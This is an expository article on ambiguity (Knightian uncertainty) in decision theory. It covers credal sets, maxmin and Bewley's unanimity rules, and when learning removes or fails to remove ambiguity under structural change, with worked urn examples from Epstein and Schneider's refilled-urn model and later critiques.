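# Ambiguity about structural change in non-stationary environments

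## Why learning usually removes ambiguity, and when it cannot

Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty that an agent does not reduce to a single probability distribution. A forecaster who will say only that the chance of a recession is between 20 and 40 percent faces ambiguity, unlike a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, who knows the odds. Ambiguity usually shrinks with experience, because an agent that samples repeatedly from an unchanging source can learn what the source is like. Learning can fail to remove ambiguity in a non-stationary environment, where the distribution or parameter that generates the data may change from one period to the next. Economists call a change in the parameters a structural break. If breaks follow no law that the agent knows, past observations cannot establish the current parameters, and part of the ambiguity may remain however much the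 agent observes.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where numerical probabilities apply and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. Later theorists, chiefly Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, seemed to make this distinction unnecessary. They showed that if a person's bets obey certain postulates, an observer can infer a probability for every event from those bets, so all uncertainty behaves like risk. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices from which such probabilities cannot be inferred.

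Ellsberg's best-known example uses two urns. In the version in EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox*, Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, Urn II holds exactly 50 of each, and a correct bet on the colour of a draw pays $100. Many people would rather bet on Urn II whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing black from Urn I is consistent with both preferences, because preferring Urn II for a bet on black implies that this probability is below one half, and preferring it for a bet on red implies that it is above one half. According to Ellsberg, many reasonable people make these choices deliberately and, after reflecting on Savage's postulates, still do not wish to follow them.

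### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Models of such people commonly replace the single distribution with a credal set, the set of probability distributions that the agent treats as admissible. The set's width measures how imprecise the agent's belief is. The agent then needs a rule for choosing, and two are standard. Under the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, the agent picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Under the unanimity rule, which Bewley developed in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the agent prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set gives it higher expected utility. If neither option passes this test, the two are unranked.

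Suppose a maxmin agent's credal set for the next draw from the unknown urn contains every chance p of black from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent's utility is linear in money, and it starts with no stake in the draw. It can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black and nothing otherwise. Buying at price q yields an expected gain of p − q, whose lowest value over the set is 0.4 − q, so the agent will pay at most 0.40.

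Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers buying only at prices below 0.40, where every admissible p exceeds the price, and prefers not buying only at prices above 0.60. Between 0.40 and 0.60 it has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither ranks the two options nor treats them as exactly equal. An agent exactly indifferent at 0.50 would buy at 0.49, but this agent still does not rank the options at that price.

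A rule that leaves options unranked does not determine what the agent does. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Here the status quo is not buying, so the agent turns down every price from 0.40 to 0.60. A buyer with no stake behaves the same way under the maxmin and unanimity rules, but an owner of the ticket does not. A maxmin owner values the ticket at 0.40 and so sells at 0.45. For an owner who follows the unanimity rule, the status quo is keeping the ticket, so that owner refuses every price up to 0.60. This difference matters for economics because only the unanimity rule makes an agent reluctant both to buy and to sell.

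Bewley's main theorem derives the credal set from the usual axioms of expected utility without completeness, the requirement that the agent rank every pair of options. The remaining axioms imply a closed, convex set of distributions, with one option preferred to another exactly when its expected value is higher under all of them. The set contains a single distribution exactly when the preference is complete. On this view, a wide credal set is another way of describing an agent that leaves many bets unranked.

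An agent that chose haphazardly among options it could not rank might be exploited. It might swap A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a small fee to end up where it started. Inertia prevents this because the agent swaps only when it prefers the new option to the one it holds. Bewley concedes that rationality permits inertia but does not require it, and that an observer who knows the agent's preferences often cannot predict its choice. He thought this indeterminacy might turn out to be real. It would help explain why people who disagree seldom bet with each other, because two such agents bet on an event only when the lowest probability one assigns to it exceeds the highest the other assigns.

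### How data close the range

Sampling can narrow the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the agent's initial information about the share of black balls is equivalent to ten imaginary earlier draws, of which between four and six were black. (Its priors are Beta distributions, a standard family for an unknown proportion, with parameters that sum to 10.) Under each prior, the chance of black on the next draw is the number of black draws, real and imaginary, divided by the total number of draws. Before any sampling, this gives 0.4 to 0.6. After 100 draws with replacement, 55 of them black, it gives 59/110 to 61/110, or about 0.536 to 0.555. Both agents now buy at 0.50, which both turned down at the start. After 1,000 draws, 550 of them black, the range is 0.5485 to 0.5505. The width of the range after n draws is 2/(10 + n).

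The same mechanism applies beyond this family. The likelihood is the probability of an observation given a parameter value. At every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two parameter values by the ratio of their likelihoods, while the prior odds enter only once. If the data come from one of the two values, and the values imply different distributions, the accumulated ratio in favour of the true value grows without bound and outweighs any finite difference in prior odds. Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind for a single prior in 1949.

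In 2002, Massimo Marinacci extended the result to sets of priors, for an agent who samples with replacement from one ambiguous urn. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, restate that if every prior gives positive weight to the true composition, all the posteriors concentrate on it. They measure ambiguity by the difference between an option's highest and lowest expected utility across the priors, which for the ticket is the width computed above. That difference goes to zero, and a maxmin agent and a unanimity agent then both behave like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who knows the urn.

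The result requires a source that stays the same, a single likelihood that the agent knows, and priors that do not exclude the truth. The parameter must also be identifiable, meaning that different values produce different data, and there must be some limit on how much data it takes to shift the priors. Without that limit, the agent in the example would have to admit priors worth any number of imaginary draws. After 1,000 real draws it would still have to admit a prior worth a billion, so the range would never narrow.

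Marinacci and Massari use small examples to show what happens when an agent is wrong about the source of its data. Their agent believes that it is sampling from an urn of three balls, of which either one or two are white and the rest are red. One of its two priors puts equal weight on the two compositions, and the other puts three quarters on two whites, so the chance of white on the first draw is 1/2 under the first prior and 7/12 under the second. Each white draw doubles the odds on two whites, and each red draw halves them. If someone secretly changes the urn so that the draws alternate between white and red, the odds and the two predictions return to their starting values after every second draw, so the ambiguity never fades. If the hidden sequence instead repeats white, white, red, the odds double with every three draws. Under both priors the agent then becomes convinced that the urn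 has two white balls, and the ambiguity disappears even though the urn keeps changing.

Even the alternating draws sustain ambiguity only because the agent considers so few compositions. Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, study agents whose priors spread over a continuum of parameter values, as the Beta priors do. With a suitably bounded set of such priors, ambiguity about a coin fades on every sequence whose share of heads stays away from 0 and 1. They assume nothing about how the data arise, and the share need not converge.

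The range narrows because the agent believes the source is fixed, whether or not it is. Suppose that the chance of black is 0.9 for a thousand draws and 0.1 for the next thousand, and that about half of the 2,000 balls come up black. The agent with ten imaginary draws now puts the chance of black between 0.4995 and 0.5005. It has almost no ambiguity left, but its estimate is wrong by 0.4. An agent that took the possibility of change seriously would correctly have kept a wider range.

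In some models, ambiguity persists even though the urn never changes. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* adds a rule that discards a prior only when its expected distance from the truth is too far above the smallest distance in the set, and a "stubbornness" parameter governs how much ambiguity remains. Any prior that puts weight on the true composition would converge to it, so the lasting disagreement must come from priors that exclude it. The model therefore relaxes one of Marinacci's assumptions and does not contradict his result. Ambiguity can also persist because an agent chooses not to learn. In Epstein and Ji's (2019) *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, a maxmin agent can spend money or mental effort to observe a signal about Ellsberg's unknown urn before betting, but under some parameter values its best plan is not to observe the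 signal at all.

The evidence on people is mixed. The stubborn-prior model was a response to a 2015 experiment in which subjects still violated Savage's postulates after statistical learning. In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025) varied how many draws subjects saw before betting on an urn with an unknown share of winning chips. They elicited beliefs separately from attitudes to ambiguity, and found that more draws moved those attitudes towards neutrality. Learning therefore seems both to sharpen people's estimates and to make them less averse to the ambiguity that remains.

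### Three ways a source can change

If the source changes by a known probability law, the agent still has a single model of the whole sequence, and ambiguity about the starting point usually fades. Suppose the chance of black is either 0.4 or 0.6 and switches between the two with probability 0.1 after each draw, and two agents start with different odds on the higher value. Each draw multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, which leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged. The possible switch then shrinks that gap by at least a fifth, so after 20 draws at most about 1 percent of it remains. Neither agent ever becomes sure of the current value, but a single distribution describes this doubt, so it is not ambiguity. Both agents can put a single price on the ticket at every date, though that price keeps changing.

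An agent that does not know the exact law but can list the candidates can treat the right one as a fixed parameter and learn it. Marinacci and Massari extend the result that ambiguity fades to models of this more general kind, provided that the data eventually single out one model or several with the same predictions. They doubt that this always happens in practice. They give the example of stock returns, where no test has settled which of several competing models is right, and an investor with a set of priors still faces ambiguity despite a great deal of data.

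An agent can learn much less when the environment changes within known limits but by no known law. Suppose someone brings a new urn before every draw, with between 40 and 60 black balls out of 100, and the agent knows nothing about how that person chooses the number. After 1,000 draws, 550 of them black, the chance of black on the next draw could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The maxmin agent still pays at most 0.40 for the ticket. If the ticket was offered at 0.50 before every draw, the unanimity agent has refused it every time and refuses it again, although buying it all 1,000 times would have earned a total of 50. Either agent can still learn from the data whatever all the urns have in common, as in the model in *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007). It can also discover that the limits are wrong. For example, a long-run share of 0.75 black would be very unlikely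 if no urn held more than 60 black balls.

Without known limits on how the urn can change, the agent cannot even narrow the probability of drawing black to a smaller range. If the next urn may hold any number of black balls from 0 to 100, the credal set runs from 0 to 1, so the maxmin agent pays nothing for the ticket and the unanimity agent cannot rank it against any price between zero and the prize. Past draws bear on the next one only if the agent adds an assumption, for example that breaks come at most once in a hundred draws or that the share never moves by more than five balls. The agent's conclusions are then only as reliable as that assumption, which is itself a limit on change.

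The agent may not even be able to list what could happen. Epstein and Ji agree that a sophisticated decision-maker would expect surprises it cannot describe, but they know of no convincing model of how that awareness should affect its current decisions. They propose that the agent plan consistently as if there will be no surprises, then optimise again when one occurs. One version of Bewley's inertia assumption covers the related case of an option whose appearance the agent had given probability zero. Under this assumption, the agent keeps its earlier plan unless the new option is better under every distribution in its set.

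These categories describe the agent's knowledge as much as the source's behavior. The alternating urn follows a regular law, but this doesn't help an agent that has never thought of alternation.

### Gaps that come from tastes

In Bewley's theory every preferential gap comes from beliefs, because one of his axioms requires the agent to rank all lotteries over outcomes once it knows the state of the world. But tastes can be incomplete too. Suppose the ticket on black pays a family heirloom instead of money, and the agent has never settled how the heirloom compares with cash, so that every value from 0.8 to 1.2 is admissible. If the chance of black is between 0.4 and 0.6, the unranked prices run from 0.32 to 0.72. If the agent then learns that the chance is exactly 0.5, they run from 0.40 to 0.60. This halves the gap, but further draws from the urn cannot narrow it because the agent still hasn't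 settled the heirloom's value.

The remaining gap looks exactly like the one in the original bet, which came from beliefs alone. With a fixed urn, an observer could tell the two gaps apart by waiting, because a gap due to beliefs closes as draws accumulate. Waiting does not help when the urn changes by no known law, because a gap due to beliefs may also stay open. A better test is to remove the draw and offer the heirloom itself for a price of 1.0. Only an agent with complete tastes can then say whether it prefers the heirloom, prefers the money, or is exactly indifferent.

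## Urns that are refilled before every draw

Epstein and Schneider based their 2007 model on urns with a permanent part, which an agent can learn about, and a part that may change. They compare three settings, each with urns of five balls.

In the first setting, the agent knows that the urn holds two black balls, two white balls and a "coin ball", which is black or white depending on a fair coin toss that the agent did not see. Each period, the agent sees one ball drawn and put back. The share of black balls is 2/5 or 3/5 with equal probability, so this *known urn* involves only risk.

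The *fixed urn* also has a coin ball, but the agent knows much less about the other four balls. One, two or three of them are black and the rest are white, and the agent has no probabilities for these three cases. The contents never change.

The *refilled urns* come in a sequence. One coin toss determines the colour of the coin ball in every urn, but a new administrator replaces the other four balls before each draw. No administrator knows what earlier urns contained or which balls were drawn, and the only rule is to include at least one ball of each colour.

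Before the first draw, the fixed urn and the first refilled urn look the same, and an agent with the preference Ellsberg described would rather bet on the known urn than on either. Epstein and Schneider argue that the agent should later treat the two cases differently. After many draws from the fixed urn, it should be as willing to bet on that urn as on the known one, in line with Marinacci's result. The refilled urns should stay less attractive than the known urn however long the agent watches, because it can learn little from past draws about what the next administrator will do. An agent with a single probability distribution cannot make these choices, because it never shows Ellsberg's preference.

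### Theories of the past, likelihoods for the future

In the model, the agent tries to learn a parameter θ, which represents the features that all draws share. A set of priors describes the agent's initial beliefs about θ. A set of likelihoods covers everything else that affects a draw. Any likelihood in the set may apply in any period, and the agent does not try to learn which one will.

For the fixed urn, θ is the share of black balls. The agent has many priors but one likelihood, because the share determines the chance of drawing black. For the refilled urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball, and the agent's single prior gives each colour a probability of one half. There are many likelihoods because m, the number of black non-coin balls in an urn, can be 1, 2 or 3 in any period. The chance of drawing black is (m + 1)/5 if the coin ball is black and m/5 if it is white.

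The agent also reconsiders how to explain past draws. Epstein and Schneider define a theory as one prior and one likelihood for each past draw. One theory, for example, is that the first urn had three black non-coin balls and the second had only one. The agent compares the probabilities that the theories give the observed draws, and discards every theory that gives them a probability less than α times the highest, where α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. Only the best-fitting theories survive when α is 1, and almost all survive when α is close to 0. The agent then updates the prior in each surviving theory by Bayes' rule, which yields a set of posteriors for θ. It repeats the test after every draw, so a discarded theory can return.

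The agent's credal set for the next draw contains every distribution of the form

p(s) = Σ ℓ(s | θ) μ(θ),

where the sum runs over the values of θ, μ is any surviving posterior and ℓ is any likelihood in the original set. The test therefore narrows the agent's view of past urns and leaves its view of future ones alone. Hindsight can make some accounts of earlier refills implausible, but the next administrator is still free to do anything the rule allows.

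Epstein and Schneider's agent follows the maxmin rule at every step. It values a plan today as today's utility plus the lowest expected value, over this credal set, of the plan's discounted value tomorrow. This makes the agent dynamically consistent, meaning it later wants to do what it planned.

### What one black draw changes

Suppose the agent admits every distribution over one, two or three black non-coin balls. Before any draw, the chance of black is lowest when exactly one non-coin ball is black. The coin ball is also black half of the time, so this chance is the average of 1/5 and 2/5, which is 0.3. By symmetry, the highest chance is 0.7. Both figures hold for the fixed urn and for the first refilled urn.

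Now a black ball comes out. For the fixed urn, the worst case for a second black draw is still one black non-coin ball. The chance of one black draw is then 3/10, and the chance of two in a row is the average of 1/25 and 4/25, which is 1/10. The chance of a second black draw after the first is therefore 1/10 divided by 3/10, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 13/25 for two black non-coin balls and 5/7 for three. Any mixed prior gives some average of these three numbers, so 1/3 is the minimum.

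When the urns are refilled, the agent can be pessimistic about each draw separately. The black draw is the weakest evidence for a black coin ball if the first urn held three black non-coin balls. The chance of drawing black was then 4/5 with a black coin ball and 3/5 with a white one, so the coin ball is black with probability 4/7. The next urn may hold only one black non-coin ball, which makes the chance of black 2/5 with a black coin ball and 1/5 with a white one. The overall chance that the next draw is black is then 4/7 × 2/5 + 3/7 × 1/5 = 11/35, or about 0.314.

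The refilled urns have the lower minimum because an agent drawing from them can suppose that the first administrator put in many black balls and the second put in few. In the fixed urn, the same four balls are in the urn for both draws. If only one of them is black, a black first draw is fairly strong evidence that the coin ball is black, which raises the chance of a second black draw.

The figure of 1/3 holds only if the agent has kept the theory behind it. That theory gave the first draw a probability of 0.3, against 0.7 for the best theory, so the agent keeps it only if α is at most 3/7. (The paper's appendix prints 3/4 here, but its formula gives 3/7.) The figure of 11/35 holds for every α, because it uses the best-fitting account of the first draw.

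| Chance that the next ball is black | Before any draw | After one black draw | After many draws, 60% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Fixed urn | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.333 to 0.714 | 0.6 |
| Refilled urns | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.314 to 0.733 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

After one black draw, a maxmin agent will pay up to 0.52 for a ticket on black from the known urn, 0.333 for one from the fixed urn and 0.314 for one from the refilled urns. An agent that follows the unanimity rule does not rank the three tickets, because each is best under some admissible distribution.

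### What many draws settle

The last column of the table follows from Epstein and Schneider's main result, their Theorem 1. It applies when θ has finitely many possible values, and it has four conditions:

- The share of each outcome in the data converges.
- One value, θ*, fits the data better than any other when the agent picks, for each outcome, the likelihood that suits it best. Formally, θ* is the unique maximiser of H(θ) = Σ φ(s) max log ℓ(s | θ), where φ(s) is the long-run share of outcome s and the maximum is over the likelihoods.
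- At least one prior gives θ* a positive probability.
- There is some positive number such that every prior gives θ* either probability zero or at least that number.

All surviving posteriors then converge uniformly to certainty about θ*. The credal set for the next draw converges to the full set of likelihoods at θ*, so the ambiguity in the likelihoods remains even though the agent learns θ*.

Suppose that 60 percent of the draws from the refilled urns are black. If the coin ball is black, the best account of the data is that each black draw came from an urn with three black non-coin balls and each white draw from an urn with one, which gives each black draw a probability of 0.8 and each white draw 0.6. If the coin ball is white, the same account gives 0.6 and 0.8. Each draw therefore favours a coin ball of its own colour by a factor of 4/3. After 100 draws, 60 of them black, the net factor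 in favour of a black coin ball is (4/3) to the power of 20, or about 315, so the agent becomes sure that the coin ball is black.

It still knows nothing about the other four balls in the next urn. One, two or three of them may be black, so the chance of black is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The range was 0.3 to 0.7 before any sampling, so learning has moved it upwards without narrowing it. This is unresolvable ambiguity, which remains even after infinitely many observations. For the fixed urn, the same data lead to a single chance of 0.6.

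A maxmin agent will now pay 0.60 for a ticket on the fixed urn but never more than 0.40 for one on the refilled urns. For a ticket on the refilled urns, the unanimity agent has a preferential gap from 0.40 to 0.80. The known urn's chance of 0.6 lies inside that gap, so the agent cannot rank a ticket on the known urn against one on the refilled urns, and with Bewley's inertia it keeps whichever it holds. The lasting preference for the known urn that Epstein and Schneider wanted to explain therefore depends on the maxmin rule as well as on the lasting ambiguity.

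The only feature of the data that affects the long-run range is whether black or white is drawn more often. With 51 percent black draws the range is 0.4 to 0.8, and with 49 percent it is 0.2 to 0.6. With 95 percent black draws it would still be 0.4 to 0.8, even though no urn the rule allows gives black a chance above 0.8. The α test only compares theories with one another, so it cannot show that all of them fit badly.

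The theorem also assumes that the share of black draws settles down, which the description of the refilled urns does not guarantee. Epstein and Schneider offer the theorem as a guide to what happens if it does. Even then, the source may be changing, because many changing processes look like a fixed one in any finite sample. Epstein and Schneider's agent knows no law governing the changes and eventually can learn nothing more, whereas an agent in a regime-switching model knows the law by which the regimes change and keeps learning which one currently holds.

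### Why ambiguity can grow before it shrinks

Before any draw from the refilled urns, the agent has no ambiguity about the coin ball, which is black with probability 1/2. The first draw creates ambiguity by replacing this single probability with a range. If the drawn ball is black, the probability that the coin ball is black becomes 2/3 if the urn held one black non-coin ball and 4/7 if it held three.

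In an earlier draft of the paper, Epstein and Schneider used this range to construct a pair of choices that no Bayesian can make together. After a black draw from each urn, the known urn's coin ball is black with probability 3/5, while the lowest probability for the ambiguous urn's coin ball is 4/7. A maxmin agent would therefore rather bet on the known urn's coin ball being black. After a white draw from each urn, it would rather bet on the known urn's coin ball being white. A Bayesian would make the first choice only if they thought the ambiguous urn's non-coin balls were mostly black, because a black draw would then be weak evidence about the coin ball. They would make the second only if they thought those balls were mostly white.

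More draws can widen the range further. Suppose three of every five balls drawn are black and the agent has α = 0.001. After five draws, the probability that the coin ball is black lies between about 0.37 and 0.82. The lower figure comes from the theory that every urn held three black non-coin balls, which makes black draws unremarkable and white draws strong evidence for a white coin ball. After 20 draws, the same theory puts the probability of a black coin ball at only 0.11. The agent still keeps this theory because the probability it gives the data is about 0.00105 of the best theory's, just above α. After 25 draws that ratio is about 0.0002, so the agent discards the theory, and the range then narrows toward 1.

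A longer sample therefore has two effects. An extreme interpretation applies to more draws, so its conclusion becomes more extreme, but the interpretation also becomes less plausible compared with its rivals. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second eventually outweighs it, sooner if α is high. Surprises can temporarily reverse the trend. In one simulated sequence, a run of black balls narrows the range and a single white ball then widens it again.

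### An investor who cannot learn everything about stocks

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor who divides wealth between stocks and a riskless asset. The mean monthly return on stocks is θ + λ, where θ is constant and the investor can learn it. The second component, λ, may take a new value every month between −λ̄ and λ̄, and the investor can learn nothing about it. The data are monthly real returns on US stocks from 1926 to 2004.

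A Bayesian investor with logarithmic utility holds a share of wealth in stocks equal to the estimated equity premium (the expected return above the riskless rate) divided by the variance of returns, σ². For a given estimate, more months of data reduce the posterior variance (the spread of the investor's single updated distribution) but do not change the optimal share.

For a maxmin investor who looks only one period ahead, the amount of data does matter. This investor first reduces the estimated premium by

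λ̄ + bσ/√t,

where t is the number of months observed and b = √(−2 ln α). If the result is positive, the investor divides it by σ² as the Bayesian does. If the estimate is too close to zero for the sign of the premium to be clear, the investor holds no stocks. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, and the first never does. When α is 0.15, the test discards a value of θ at roughly the conventional 5 percent significance level.

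The Bayesian's computed position in stocks averages 176 percent of wealth, which requires heavy borrowing. It shows no upward trend and is higher in the 1960s than at the peak of the 1990s boom. With α = 0.15 and λ̄ = 0, the maxmin investor holds more than 20 percent in stocks in the early 1960s, only 5.8 percent in December 1976, and 59.3 percent in December 2004. To match the last two positions, a Bayesian would have needed to be almost certain in 1926 that the premium was negative, with a prior mean of −6.41 percent a year and a standard deviation of 0.88 points. That Bayesian would have bet against stocks in every year before 1963.

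The upward trend comes entirely from ambiguity that fades, since λ̄ is zero in this case. Adding a small unlearnable component lowers the whole path. If λ̄ is 0.001 a month, the long-run range of possible premia is 2.4 percentage points a year. The share in stocks is then about 33 percentage points lower at any date when the investor still holds some, and the investor stays out of the market for long periods.

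An investor who followed the unanimity rule with inertia would instead keep any share between the best one for the lowest premium and the best one for the highest. That range would be about 66 percentage points wide even if θ were known exactly. Two such investors with the same beliefs and data could therefore hold very different portfolios forever if they started with different shares.

The maxmin investor's horizon also affects how much they invest in stocks. After five years of very bad data, with a sample premium of −15 percent, an investor with a ten-year horizon puts close to 30 percent of wealth into stocks, whereas one looking one period ahead would hold none. The long-horizon investor does best when the premium is clearly positive or clearly negative, and worst when its sign is in doubt. After a bad start, high returns would bring the estimate back towards zero, so stocks pay off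 when the investor's future prospects get worse.

Epstein and Schneider compute these positions but do not test them against households' actual portfolios. They show that a modest amount of unlearnable variation can outweigh decades of data in an investor's decision.

### Where the line between learnable and unlearnable comes from

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes this line as given. An agent that has classed the non-coin balls as unlearnable keeps the range of 0.4 to 0.8 even if every administrator happens to put in two black and two white balls. The agent might try to avoid this by adding a parameter value for urns that never change and using the data to decide whether it applies.

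That attempt fails under the α test because the test does not penalize a theory for the flexibility that lets it fit past draws more closely. If the coin ball is black and every urn holds two other black balls, the theory of an unchanging urn gives each black draw a probability of 0.6 and each white draw 0.4. Under a theory of changing urns, one can assume with hindsight that the urn held three black non-coin balls whenever a black ball was drawn and one whenever a white ball was drawn. The probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.6. This theory fits every draw better, so by Theorem 1 the agent becomes certain that the urns change, although they do not.

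Epstein and Schneider's 2007 model also had no counterpart to de Finetti's theorem, which provides a foundation for Bayesian learning. The theorem shows that an agent who has a single distribution and considers the order of the observations irrelevant must believe that they are independent draws from one fixed but unknown source. This connects a simple property of the agent's bets to a complete model of learning.

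Epstein and Seo (2010) start from the idea that an agent may have the same information about every draw but no reason to think the draws are alike. In *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, they prove two theorems that assume the maxmin rule and an axiom called Symmetry, under which the agent is indifferent between a bet and the same bet with the draws reordered. The theorems differ in whether the agent gains by mixing the two bets.

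Suppose the chance of black lies between 0.4 and 0.8. One ticket pays 1 if the first ball is black and the second white, and another pays 1 for the reverse order. If the urns may differ, the worst case for the first ticket is a chance of 0.4 on the first draw and 0.8 on the second, which makes it worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The second ticket is also worth 0.08, but holding half of each is worth 0.16, because the chances that are worst for one ticket are best for the other. If a single urn produces both draws, the worst case for either ticket is a chance of 0.8 on both draws, so each is worth 0.16 and mixing them adds nothing.

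Epstein and Seo's axiom of Strong Exchangeability rules out any gain from this kind of mixing. Under this axiom, the agent is unsure which source it faces but certain that the source stays the same, as with the fixed urn.

The second theorem fits the refilled urns. It replaces Strong Exchangeability with Orthogonal Independence, an axiom for cases where the poorly understood influences on different draws are unrelated. The axiom fails, for example, for someone who knows that exactly one coin in a sequence is biased but not which one. A further axiom, Superconvexity, strengthens the usual preference for hedging, and Epstein and Seo could not determine whether it follows from the others. An agent who satisfies all the axioms has a single prior over sets of likelihoods. Before any draw from the refilled urns, that agent gives equal weight to the ranges 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8. The agent values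 a ticket on black at the average of the two lower ends, 0.3, which is the same value as in the 2007 model.

The two models differ once sampling begins. In Epstein and Seo's version, the agent's belief about the coin ball remains a single distribution after every draw, so the signals never make it ambiguous. The agent updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using one likelihood for each candidate range instead of the best one in hindsight. If all draws are alike and the agent initially allows for that possibility, it will learn that they are. But the axioms leave open which likelihoods the agent uses, so they do not determine what it infers from a given sample. They also do not cover an agent who faces ambiguity about both a permanent feature and changing ones. Epstein and Seo write down a formula for such an agent but leave its axioms as an open problem.

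Epstein and Seo (2011) explain part of the difficulty in *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?*, which describes a trade-off between symmetry, dynamic consistency and ambiguity. The 2007 agent is dynamically consistent, but it violates Symmetry with the refilled urns. Before any draw, it values a ticket on the first ball being black at 0.3. To value a ticket on the second ball being black, it considers what it will think after the first draw. The lowest chance of black will then be 11/35 if the first ball is black and 4/15 if it is white. In the worst case, the first ball is black with probability 0.3, so the second ticket is worth about 0.281. The agent values the second ticket less even though it knows nothing that distinguishes the second urn from the first. Epstein and Seo's 2010 theorems assume Symmetry, so they cannot serve as a foundation for the 2007 model as it stands.

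Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, go further in deriving the line between learnable and unlearnable from the agent's preferences. They consider only beliefs that combine exact probabilities for some events with complete ignorance about finer distinctions. In their urn example, a single administrator chooses some of the 100 balls once and for all, and the rest vary in ways the agent does not understand. If 60 balls are permanent and half of those are red, the chance of drawing red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The parameter the agent hopes to learn is such a range instead of a single probability. The model also allows for unknown correlation between draws.

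A policy problem has the same structure. A regulator faces many markets, each with two firms that may enter. In some markets, both entering and both staying out are equilibria, and the regulator has no theory of which one occurs. Data from many markets can therefore give at most a range for how often both firms enter. We can infer from the regulator's bets which ranges it considers possible and how likely it finds each, but not whether it is right about what the data can and cannot reveal.

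### When the test discards too much

The α test has another drawback, even for an urn that never changes. *Learning under Ambiguity – A Note on the Belief Dynamics of Epstein and Schneider (2007)* (Heyen, 2014) considers two urns with three balls each, one black, one white and one unknown. A fair coin decided the colour of the unknown ball in the first urn. The agent has no information about the unknown ball in the second urn and admits every prior. Before sampling, a maxmin agent values a ticket on black at 1/2 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second.

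Now a black ball comes out of each urn, and α is 4/5. For the coin-toss urn, the probability that the unknown ball is black rises to 2/3, so the chance of another black draw is 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the theory that best explains the draw is that the unknown ball is black, in which case the draw had probability 2/3. The agent discards every prior under which the draw had a probability below 4/5 of 2/3, or 8/15. This rules out the even prior, under which the probability was 1/2, and all the more pessimistic ones. Among the surviving priors, the lowest probability that the unknown ball was black is 3/5, and the draw raises this to 3/4. The lowest chance of another black draw is then 7/12, which is more than 5/9, so the agent now prefers to bet on the ambiguous urn even though it is modelled as averse to ambiguity.

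This choice is not incoherent in itself, since a Bayesian who had expected the unknown ball to be black would make it too. But Heyen's agent began without leaning towards either colour, yet after one draw it is more confident that the unknown ball is black than someone who knew that a fair coin had decided its colour.

A lower α prevents the reversal in this example, but Heyen proves that for any positive α, an urn with enough unknown balls can produce it under some set of priors and some run of draws. For α = 0.15, the value from the portfolio application, his proof guarantees that such a case exists with 20 unknown balls. The reversal can also occur with Epstein and Schneider's own fixed urn. If α is above 5/7, one black draw raises the lowest probability of another black draw above the known urn's 0.52.

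Heyen leaves open whether something similar happens with many likelihoods. It can happen for bets on the coin ball. With α equal to 1, a black draw leaves only the theory that the urn held three black non-coin balls, so the coin ball is white with probability 3/7. For the known urn that probability is 2/5, so the agent prefers to bet on a white coin ball in the refilled urns. This cannot happen for bets on the next ball from the refilled urns, because the lowest chance of black never exceeds 0.4 and the known urn's chance is always higher.

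Heyen offers two fixes. In the first, the agent never rejects certain priors, such as the even one, and compares every other prior with the least plausible of these instead of with the best-fitting prior. The second, which he prefers, sets α to zero so that the agent never rejects any prior. The agent must then exclude extreme priors from the start, for example by requiring each prior to give every composition of the urn at least some minimum probability. Otherwise a prior that puts all its probability on one composition would never change, and the agent would learn nothing. In his examples, the ranges then narrow smoothly around the posterior of the Bayesian who started from the even prior.

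Both repairs work for the fixed urn, and Heyen suggests that they may also help when there are many likelihoods. For the refilled urns, however, they can stop the agent from learning the colour of the coin ball. A sample with 60 percent black draws fits a black coin ball with two other black balls in every urn and a white coin ball with three other black balls in every urn equally well, because the chance of black is 0.6 in both cases. Under the original test, the agent discards the second theory because a more flexible account fits the data better by a growing margin. With α at zero, the agent never discards it. The agent also keeps the second theory if it protects the theory of two black non-coin balls in every urn, since both fit the long-run data equally well. The agent then continues to allow both near-certainty that the coin ball is black and near-certainty that it is white, and the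 range for the next draw widens from 0.4–0.8 to almost 0.2–0.8.

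## Sequences whose frequencies never settle

In the refilled-urn example, the credal set described the agent's beliefs, but a credal set can also describe a feature of the data. An example of such data is a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

| Block just finished | Entries so far | Ones so far | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
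| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

After k blocks the sequence has 2ᵏ − 1 entries. If the last block was zeros, the number of ones is 1 + 4 + 16 + …, which adds up to (2ᵏ − 1)/3, so the share of ones is exactly 1/3. If the last block was ones, there are (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/3 of them, and the share approaches 2/3 from above as k grows. Within a block the share moves in one direction, so it swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever.

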